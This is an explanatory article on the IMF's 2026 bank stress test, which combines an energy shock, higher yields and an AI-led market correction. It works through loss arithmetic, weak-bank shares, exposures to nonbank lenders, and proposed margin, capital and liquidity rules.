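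The scenario combined an energy price shock, higher inflation and bond yields, and an AI-led market correction. IMF staff have to turn such a scenario into numbers for the test. The IMF's *Online Annex Chapter 1* (2025) charts six variables for the previous year's test: economic growth, unemployment, short-term and long-term interest rates, the gap between those two rates, and the extra yield on corporate bonds. It has no chart for share prices.

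Neither Vamvakidis and Wu's summary nor the accounts by Colliander and 后 state how large a fall in share prices the staff assumed in 2026. This is a serious gap, because banks that could survive a 20 per cent fall in AI shares might not survive a 50 per cent one.

The next step is to estimate what each bank would lose. None of the three accounts gives the IMF's equations for 2026, but stress tests usually start with loans:

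Loan loss = amount lent × probability of default × share lost in a default

Suppose the bank above has lent 1,000. The recession and high energy bills cause 5 per cent of its loans to default, and it recovers 60 per cent of what those borrowers owe. It loses 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 20.

The bank also loses money on its bonds when yields rise:

Bond loss ≈ value of bonds × duration × rise in yields

Duration measures how sensitive a bond's price is to its yield. A bond with a duration of five loses roughly 5 per cent of its value when yields rise by one percentage point. If a bank holds 200 worth of these bonds and yields rise by 1.5 points, it loses about 15 (200 × 5 × 0.015).

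Against these losses, the bank still earns interest and fees. The table leaves out tax and dividends.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capital at the start | 130 |
| Interest and fees, after running costs | +20 |
| Losses on loans | −20 |
| Losses on bonds | −15 |
| **Capital at the end** | **115** |

The result depends partly on accounting. Banks can usually ignore price falls on bonds they intend to keep until repayment. If the bank in the example treated all its bonds this way, it would report no bond loss and its ratio would stay at 13 per cent. But a bank that needs cash may have to sell those bonds. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and regulators closed the bank two days after the announcement.

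The table omits shares because most banks own few of them. An AI correction would hurt banks mainly through their borrowers, such as a neocloud that cannot refinance its debts or an electrician who loses a job building data centres.

In the Federal Reserve's 2026 stress test, 32 large American banks would lose nearly $708 billion in a severe recession, including $625 billion on loans, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"*. Credit cards alone would account for almost a third of all the losses. The banks' combined CET1 ratio would fall from 12.8 per cent to a low of 11.2 per cent. The Federal Reserve used a different scenario from the IMF, so the similar fall in the ratio in the two tests is partly a coincidence. Still, the breakdown of losses suggests that an AI correction would do banks much more harm if it caused a recession than if it only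 made shareholders poorer.

### What counts as a weak bank

In the 2025 test, IMF staff counted a bank as weak if its CET1 ratio ended below 7 per cent, according to the IMF blog article *Growth of Nonbanks is Revealing New Financial Stability Risks* (2025). International rules set a minimum of 4.5 per cent and add a 2.5 per cent buffer for bad times, for a total of 7 per cent.

The staff probably used a similar rule in 2026, but Vamvakidis and Wu mention only "regulatory limits", without giving a number. The limits are higher for the largest banks, because their failure would do the most damage. If the staff applied those higher limits, a very large bank could count as weak with a ratio of 8 per cent.

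A bank that is weak in this sense is still solvent. With a capital ratio of 6.5 per cent, it has $65 of capital for every $1,000 of risk-weighted assets. Regulators would restrict its dividends and bonuses until it had rebuilt its buffer.

The bank could harm the wider economy if it rebuilds the buffer by lending less. To get back to 7 per cent, it needs either 5 of new capital or a cut of about 7 per cent in its risk-weighted assets, from 1,000 to about 929. Investors may not want to buy new bank shares just after a crash, so the bank would have to cut its assets. Some sound companies would then lose their loans even though no bank had failed.

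The combined ratio of 11.5 per cent does not protect these banks, because a strong bank's capital does not cover a weak bank's losses. If the weak banks had an average ratio of 6.5 per cent and held 22 per cent of the risk-weighted assets, the others would average about 12.9 per cent. The IMF calls the weak group "pockets of weakness", and the World Socialist Web Site remarks that some of the pockets seem rather large. The remark is fair, since the group accounts for more than a fifth of the world's banking.

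### How much of the damage comes from AI

The 22 per cent figure results from the whole scenario, and there is no simple way to work out how much of it comes from the AI correction. Suppose a bank starts with a ratio of 10 per cent. The energy shock and higher yields lower the ratio by 2 percentage points, and the AI correction lowers it by another 1.5. The ratio ends at 6.5 per cent, and the bank counts as weak. Either shock alone would have left the ratio at 8 per cent or more, so the bank is weak only because both happened.

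Colliander et al. report only the combined effect of the AI correction, expensive energy and high yields. IMF staff could also run the scenario without the AI correction. The difference between the two results would show how many more banks become weak when the correction happens while energy is already expensive and yields are already high.

An AI correction by itself might do much less damage, because yields fall in most slumps and banks then gain on the bonds they own. If yields fell by one point, the bank in the example would gain about 10, enough to cover half its loan losses, though it would probably earn less interest on new loans.

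Still, the shocks are worth testing together. In the April 2026 edition, IMF staff noted that shares and long-term government bonds had fallen at the same time in the United States, the euro area, Britain and Japan. They saw this as further evidence that these bonds protect investors less than they used to. A bank that relies on its bonds to gain value in a stock-market crash could therefore lose on both its bonds and its loans.

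### Are banks weaker than a year ago?

The weak group's share of global banking assets has grown by 4 percentage points from 18 per cent in the 2025 test, but the two tests used different scenarios. In 2025 the staff modelled stagflation, a recession combined with higher inflation, along with rising yields on government debt. The 2025 figures for the combined ratio come from a summary by the Spanish bank Santander.

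| | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Recession, higher inflation, rising government bond yields | Energy price shock, higher inflation and bond yields, AI-led correction |
| Combined CET1 ratio before | 13.0% | About 13% |
| Combined CET1 ratio after | 12.3% | About 11.5% |
| Fall (percentage points) | 0.7 | About 1.5 |
| Weak banks' share of assets | 18% | 22% |

The starting ratio for 2026 is the final ratio plus the reported fall. It suggests that banks entered both tests with about the same capital relative to their risks, then lost twice as much in the second. The most likely reason is a harsher scenario, but banks could also have become more exposed to the kinds of loss in it, for example by buying more long-term bonds.

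The average could also hide some deterioration. If strong banks had added capital while weak ones lost it, the combined starting ratio would still be about 13 per cent.

Applying the 2025 scenario to the banks as they are now could show how much of the increase comes from the new scenario and how much from the banks themselves. If banks holding 17 per cent of assets came out weak, banks would have become slightly stronger, and the new scenario would account for the whole increase. If the result were 21 per cent, most of the increase would come from the banks.

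Even then, a small change in one large bank's condition can noticeably shift the share of weak banks. If a bank with 2 per cent of global banking assets ends the test at 6.9 per cent instead of 7.1, the share rises by 2 percentage points. A few very large banks could account for the entire rise from 18 to 22 per cent.

There is no steady trend either. In October 2025 IMF staff said the weak group had shrunk over the previous two years but was still sizeable. The 2026 result is good evidence that many banks would struggle in a crisis of this kind, but it does little to show that they are weaker than a year ago.

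### Losses that come back through other lenders

Testing each bank separately can miss losses that start elsewhere in the financial system. Banks lend to hedge funds, private credit funds and to private equity funds, which buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money. American banks' loans to nonbank financial institutions grew by 18 per cent this year, and their exposures to private equity and private credit by 30 per cent, according to October report figures cited by the World Socialist Web Site. Vamvakidis and Wu add that links with nonbanks are deepening at the same banks that fell short of capital in the test.

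GlobalCapital's *Non-bank lenders raise ‘spectre’ of risk to stability, warns IMF* reported in October 2025 that several banks in the United States and the euro area had exposures to nonbanks greater than their tier 1 capital, which is CET1 plus a few similar instruments. If a bank's exposure equals 120 per cent of its capital and it loses a tenth of that exposure, it loses 12 per cent of its capital. That loss could push a weaker bank below its regulatory minimum or frighten its depositors into withdrawing their money.

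A hedge fund's losses reach a bank when the fund's collateral no longer covers its loan. If a fund has borrowed 60 against shares worth 100, the bank loses money only if it has to sell the shares for less than 60. That can happen if the fund misses a margin call and several banks try to sell the same shares at once. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in March 2021 after making heavily leveraged bets on a few companies, its banks lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

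Private credit funds that have promised to lend on demand can pass on a shortage of cash before anyone has defaulted. Suppose a fund has promised to lend companies 100, has 20 in cash and can borrow 50 from a bank. If all the companies ask for the loans at once, the fund uses its cash, borrows the 50, and is still 30 short. It can ask its investors for the rest if they have agreed to provide more money. Otherwise it has to sell loans in a bad market or break its promise.

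Those investors are often pension funds and insurers, which may be short of cash themselves. They have put more of their money into assets that are hard to sell, including private credit, and have increased their use of derivatives, which can require cash payments at short notice. If a pension fund has 100 in assets, of which 30 are private loans and property, and suddenly needs 7 in cash, it has to sell a tenth of the other 70. It will probably sell government bonds and shares, which are the easiest to sell.

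British pension funds had this problem in September 2022. Rising yields led to margin calls on their derivatives, so they sold government bonds, which pushed yields up further and led to more margin calls. The Bank of England had to buy bonds to stop the spiral. Banks can lose money in such an episode even if they have lent nothing to pension funds, because they own the same bonds. They may also lose deposits when pension funds and insurers withdraw cash to meet their payments.

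### A lower ratio without a loss

Lending the private credit fund its 50 lowers the bank's CET1 ratio, even though the bank has not lost any money. Regulators count only part of an unused credit line as a loan, but they count the full amount once the fund draws it. The ratio also falls if existing loans become riskier and get a higher risk weight.

The table continues with the bank that had 115 of capital after the stress scenario. It has promised nonbanks 100 in credit lines, which count at 40 per cent until drawn and 100 per cent afterwards. It has also lent them 200, and a downgrade raises the weight of those loans from 20 to 50 per cent.

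| | Capital | Risk-weighted assets | CET1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the stress scenario | 115 | 1,000 | 11.5% |
| Nonbanks draw all their credit lines | 115 | 1,060 | 10.8% |
| The older loans are downgraded | 115 | 1,120 | 10.3% |
| The bank loses 10 on the older loans | 105 | 1,115 | 9.4% |

The ratio falls by 2.1 percentage points in total, more than half of it before the bank loses anything. The bank also has to find 100 in cash for the credit lines, possibly while its depositors are nervous.

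IMF staff ran a test of this kind in October 2025, separately from the main one. They assumed that nonbanks became riskier and drew all their credit lines. *Growth of Nonbanks is Revealing New Financial Stability Risks* reports that capital ratios would fall by more than one percentage point at banks holding about 10 per cent of American banking assets and 30 per cent of European banking assets. The scenario is severe, since nonbanks rarely all draw their credit at once. Adding its results to those of the main test could count some losses twice.

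Neither Vamvakidis and Wu nor Colliander reports a new version of this test for 2026. If the 22 per cent figure leaves out these effects, it could be too low for a crisis in which hedge funds and private credit funds were also in trouble.

### Why the IMF does not call these exposures systemic

The IMF judged that banks' exposures to private equity, private credit and other nonbanks "do not appear to pose systemic risks on their own", as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site. Its staff added that the exposures could cause meaningful losses under severe stress.

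The first part is plausible because other people usually lose money before the banks do. If a private credit fund has made loans worth 100 and borrowed 40 of that from a bank, the fund's investors bear the first 60 of any losses. Even if borrowers never repaid half of the 100, the bank could still get all its money back.

But this protection is weaker when a bank has lent to several borrowers that depend on the same business. Suppose a private equity fund buys a data-centre company with a loan from a private credit fund. A bank may have lent to both funds and to the company. Its records show three borrowers with separate collateral, but all three loans depend on whether the data centre can find tenants. In an AI correction, the bank could lose on all three at once.

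The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, reports a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. Its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, says that high capital ratios are supporting the banks and that insurers and pension funds have withstood rising yields and volatile markets. ECB staff are more worried about investment funds, where growing leverage and withdrawals could expose a shortage of cash. They also warn that many nonbanks could lose money at the same time because the values of their investments tend to fall together.

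## What the IMF asks governments and regulators to do

The IMF's advice matters only if national authorities act on it, because the IMF cannot order a bank or a hedge fund to borrow less. Vamvakidis and Wu ask these authorities to put public debt on a sustainable path, strengthen defences against cyberattacks, and limit leverage and liquidity mismatches in AI, private credit and other nonbank sectors. An institution has a liquidity mismatch if it may have to pay out cash faster than it can sell its assets.

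In October 2026, IMF staff wanted requirements aimed at banks' exposures to the AI sector. Singling out AI in this way appears to be new. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* (2025) recommended smaller government deficits, internationally agreed bank rules and closer oversight of nonbanks. The April 2026 summary, *全球金融稳定报告 概要* (2026), asked for better data on nonbanks and more stress tests, but judged that AI companies' circular financing posed only a limited threat to stability.

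### Why act before a crash

Governments usually soften a recession by cutting taxes or spending more, while central banks lower interest rates. According to Santander's summary of the October report, these policies have less room to reduce financial risks today than they had during much of the past two decades. Xinhua reports that the IMF therefore wants policymakers to prioritise resilience, transparency and preparedness.

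The United States had plenty of room to cut interest rates and borrow when the dot-com bubble burst. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5 to 1.75 per cent during 2001, and Congress cut taxes. The federal government had run a surplus in 2000, and its debt to outside investors was about a third of yearly output. That debt is now roughly as large as yearly output.

At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a government with debt of 35 per cent of output pays 1.75 per cent of output in interest each year, while one with debt of 100 per cent pays 5 per cent. If yields rise by one percentage point, the yearly bill eventually grows by 0.35 per cent of output for the first government and 1 per cent for the second. Investors may also demand higher yields if the more indebted government announces a large rescue package, which would undo part of the package's benefit.

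Governments may need the same money for other emergencies. 金融界 reports that the IMF is concerned that those with high debts and deficits may be unable to protect consumers if oil prices jump again.

Inflation limits how far central banks can cut interest rates, and AI may be adding to it. Kevin Warsh, chairman of the Federal Reserve since May 2026, discussed AI with Georgieva in Bangkok on 16 October. According to ThaiPublica, he said that the enormous investment in new technology was raising demand and inflation in the short run, and that productivity gains would come later. If so, the Federal Reserve has a reason to keep rates high during the boom, though a bust would ease inflationary pressure.

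High inflation does not rule out emergency help for markets either. When the Bank of England bought government bonds to rescue pension funds in 2022, British inflation was about 10 per cent and the Bank was raising interest rates. It could do both because the purchases were small and temporary. The IMF's argument is therefore stronger for a long recession, which might need years of low rates and government support, than for a few days of panic selling. In April, IMF staff had also told authorities to keep emergency lending tools ready.

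### Higher margins for investors

Colliander reports that IMF staff want authorities to curb excessive leverage in AI exposures, including leverage through derivatives and margin lending. The aim is to reduce the forced sales that can turn a moderate fall in prices into a large one. Neither Colliander nor Vamvakidis and Wu give a figure for excessive leverage.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve sets the initial margin, the part of a share purchase that investors must pay for with their own money. It has been 50 per cent since 1974. Industry rules, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees, also require a maintenance margin of at least 25 per cent, below which the broker makes a margin call. With an initial margin of m and a maintenance margin of k, the price fall that triggers the call is:

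Fall = 1 − (1 − m)/(1 − k)

The table shows what a higher initial margin would do for an investor who has $50,000 and borrows as much as possible.

| Initial margin | Shares bought | Loan | Loss if shares fall 30% | Price fall that triggers a margin call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | 33% |
| 60% | $83,333 | $33,333 | $25,000 | 47% |
| 75% | $66,667 | $16,667 | $20,000 | 67% |

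Raising the initial margin from 50 to 75 per cent cuts by a third the value of shares an investor can buy with a given sum, and doubles the price fall the investor can withstand before a margin call.

The Federal Reserve changed the initial margin requirement 22 times between 1934 and 1974, setting it anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent. Hsieh and Miller (1990), in *Margin Regulation and Stock Market Volatility*, found no convincing evidence that these changes had made share prices steadier. Their study covers everyday volatility better than crashes, which are rare, but it is a reason to expect less from margin requirements than the arithmetic suggests.

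Hedge funds can also get around a rule on loans by using derivatives. In a total return swap, a bank pays the fund any gain on a share and the fund pays the bank for any loss, so the fund has the same exposure as an owner. A fund that wants $100 million of exposure needs $50 million of its own money under the Federal Reserve's rule for share purchases. Under the standard international schedule for swaps, it needs only $15 million, though banks may use their own models to set a different amount. Credit Suisse accepted margins of 7.5 per cent on many of its swaps with Archegos. Raising margins on loans alone would make swaps more attractive, which is probably why the IMF mentions both.

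For small savers, the SEC already limits most leveraged funds to about twice the risk of the share or index they follow. In December 2025 its staff told nine fund companies that it would stop reviewing their plans for funds with higher multiples. The limit blocks the funds that would have to sell the most after a fall in prices, but it still allows two-times funds on single AI shares.

Regulators also need to know who has borrowed. According to Xinhua, Chapter 2 of the October 2026 report recommends better data on hedge funds, targeted rules and changes to how markets work. Hedgeweek's *IMF calls for closer monitoring as hedge funds expand market footprint* also stresses the monitoring of hedge funds' leverage. But hedge funds hold only about 5 per cent of nonbank assets, so rules covering them alone would miss most of the sector.

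### Capital and concentration rules for banks

Vamvakidis and Wu recommend "sectoral capital and concentration requirements" for banks' exposures to AI, private credit and other nonbanks. The capital requirements would make banks fund more of each loan with shareholders' money, and the concentration requirements would limit their total lending to a sector.

Suppose a bank must have capital equal to 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. A $100 million loan to a neocloud has a risk weight of 100 per cent, so the bank needs $10 million of capital for it. If the regulator raises the weight to 150 per cent, the bank needs $15 million. The higher requirement lets the bank absorb a larger loss and gives it a reason to lend to someone else.

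International rules already limit a bank's exposure to any one borrower, or group of connected borrowers, to 25 per cent of its tier 1 capital. But a bank with $130 million of capital can lend $25 million each to a neocloud, a data-centre builder, a private credit fund and a power company without breaching that limit. All four may depend on demand for AI. A 30 per cent loss on the combined $100 million would equal 23 per cent of the bank's capital. Capping AI lending at half the bank's capital would reduce the loans to $65 million and the loss to 15 per cent of capital.

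Countries have adopted similar sector rules before. Switzerland introduced an extra capital requirement for mortgages in 2013, and in 2018 France limited its largest banks' exposure to any single large, heavily indebted French company to 5 per cent of their capital. Regulators can identify a mortgage or a debt ratio fairly easily, but AI would be harder to define, because a power company may have built half its new plants for data centres, and Microsoft would be highly profitable without any. A rule based on the borrower's debts and its dependence on a few AI customers would target the risk better than one based on a list of technology companies.

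Regulators have different legal powers. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can order higher capital requirements for banks' lending to other financial institutions, but could only recommend them for loans to AI companies. In the euro area, national authorities can set capital buffers for particular sectors, and the European Central Bank can raise them. The Federal Reserve has a capital buffer for booms, but it covers private lending in general, and the Fed had never used it by the end of 2025. American bank regulators would probably have to write a new rule to impose a capital charge on AI loans alone.

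### Limits on promises of ready cash

In April the IMF noted that investors were withdrawing money from private credit funds faster because they feared borrowers' credit quality was worsening. These funds cannot easily meet withdrawal requests, since their loans may have years to run.

Suppose a fund has $10 million in cash and $90 million in loans, and investors ask for $20 million back. If buyers will pay only 80 cents on the dollar, the fund has to sell $12.5 million of loans to raise the missing $10 million. The investors who stay bear the $2.5 million loss, which gives everyone a reason to leave early. If the fund is allowed to limit withdrawals to 5 per cent of its original assets each quarter, it pays out $5 million at a time and can use loan repayments to help meet later requests. Investors who need their money sooner have to wait, and some of them may request withdrawals early in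 case they need the money.

Securities regulators usually write these rules. Under European Union rules that took effect in April 2026, funds that make loans must generally be closed to early withdrawals unless their managers can show that the funds can handle them. The rules also cap leverage, limiting a fund's exposures to 175 per cent of its investors' money if it allows withdrawals and 300 per cent if it is closed.

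Funds that promise to lend on demand need a different remedy, because the cash goes to borrowers. Regulators could require these funds to hold more cash against their promises, or require banks to hold more against the credit lines that the funds rely on. Under international liquidity rules, banks must assume that nonbank financial firms will draw 40 per cent of their unused ordinary credit lines in a crisis. A bank with $100 million of these unused lines needs to hold $40 million in cash or easily sold assets. Raising the assumption to 60 per cent would require another $20 million.

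### Warnings and looser rules

The Bank of England raised concerns about AI-related borrowing in July 2026, before the IMF's October report, and Reuters reported another warning from the Bank in late November. The European Central Bank's November review focused more on leverage at investment funds. In December 2025, the Bank of England began testing how banks, private equity firms and private credit funds would react to a severe shock. The exercise, whose final results are due in early 2027, should show some of the knock-on effects that tests of individual banks can miss.

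The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, published recommendations on nonbank leverage in July 2025. It suggested minimum margins, direct limits on borrowing, and extra charges for concentrated positions. Like the IMF, it depends on national authorities to carry out its advice, and it lets each of them choose which tools to use.

Regulators instead loosened some bank capital standards in late 2025. In November, American regulators agreed to lower a leverage requirement for the largest banks, saying the old one discouraged them from holding safe government bonds. In December, the Bank of England's committee lowered its benchmark for the banking system's tier 1 capital from about 14 to 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets. Neither change was about AI, and a bank can hold less capital overall while keeping more against risky loans. But both changes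 leave less capital to absorb losses on AI loans, and in April 2026 the IMF warned against weakening bank standards.

### Would the rules do more harm than good?

One objection is that regulators are poor judges of which investments are worthwhile, so a capital charge could stop a data centre that would have been useful. The charge in the earlier example requires another $5 million of capital per $100 million loan. If shareholders expect a return of 12 per cent and the bank's other funding costs 5 per cent, the charge adds $350,000 a year to the cost of the loan, or 0.35 percentage points. This would stop only projects that were barely profitable. The charge would have little effect on the hyperscalers, which can sell bonds instead, so it would fall mainly on the weaker companies that worry the IMF most. That is sensible for financial stability, but it could also protect the hyperscalers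 from new competitors.

The objection that lending will move elsewhere is better supported. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-prudential Regulation Leak?*, studied British banks whose regulator had raised their capital requirements. These banks lent less, but branches of foreign banks outside the regulator's control lent more and offset about a third of the reduction, so lending still fell overall.

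A closer parallel is the American guidance from 2013 that discouraged banks from lending to heavily indebted companies. *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that nonbanks took over some of this lending and borrowed more from banks, possibly to fund these loans. Two of the three American bank regulators withdrew the guidance in December 2025, partly because they thought it had pushed loans to where they could not see them.

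The IMF's proposal partly deals with this by covering banks' exposures to nonbanks as well as to AI companies. Suppose a private credit fund makes the $100 million loan and borrows $60 million of it from a bank. If the bank's loan has a risk weight of 20 per cent, the bank needs only $1.2 million of capital, compared with $10 million if it had lent to the company itself. Some of that difference is justified, because the fund's investors bear the first $40 million of losses. A higher weight for loans to such funds would reduce the incentive to lend indirectly, but it would not affect funds that borrow from insurers or from banks abroad.

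Small investors can also move their money abroad. In August 2026, Yicai reported that South Korean savers were turning to highly leveraged American funds despite regulation at home. This is an argument for common international rules, though countries are slow to agree on them.

The most worrying objection is that a new rule could trigger the sales it was meant to prevent. An investor with $100,000 of shares and a $70,000 loan has a stake of $30,000. If the maintenance margin rises from 25 to 40 per cent, that stake can support only $75,000 of shares, so the investor has to sell $25,000 worth or add cash, even though the share price has not moved. In June 2015 Chinese regulators cracked down on unofficial margin lending after a steep rise in share prices, and Shanghai's main index fell by about 30 per cent in less than four weeks. The market was already very expensive and might have fallen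 anyway, but forced sales by leveraged investors made the crash worse.

Regulators can avoid most of this by raising the initial margin and leaving the maintenance margin unchanged, so that the higher requirement applies only to new purchases. They can also phase in capital charges as old loans mature. Both methods work slowly, so they are useful only if regulators start while lenders are still willing to lend and prices are fairly calm. Xinhua reports that the IMF still considered financial conditions relatively loose in October.
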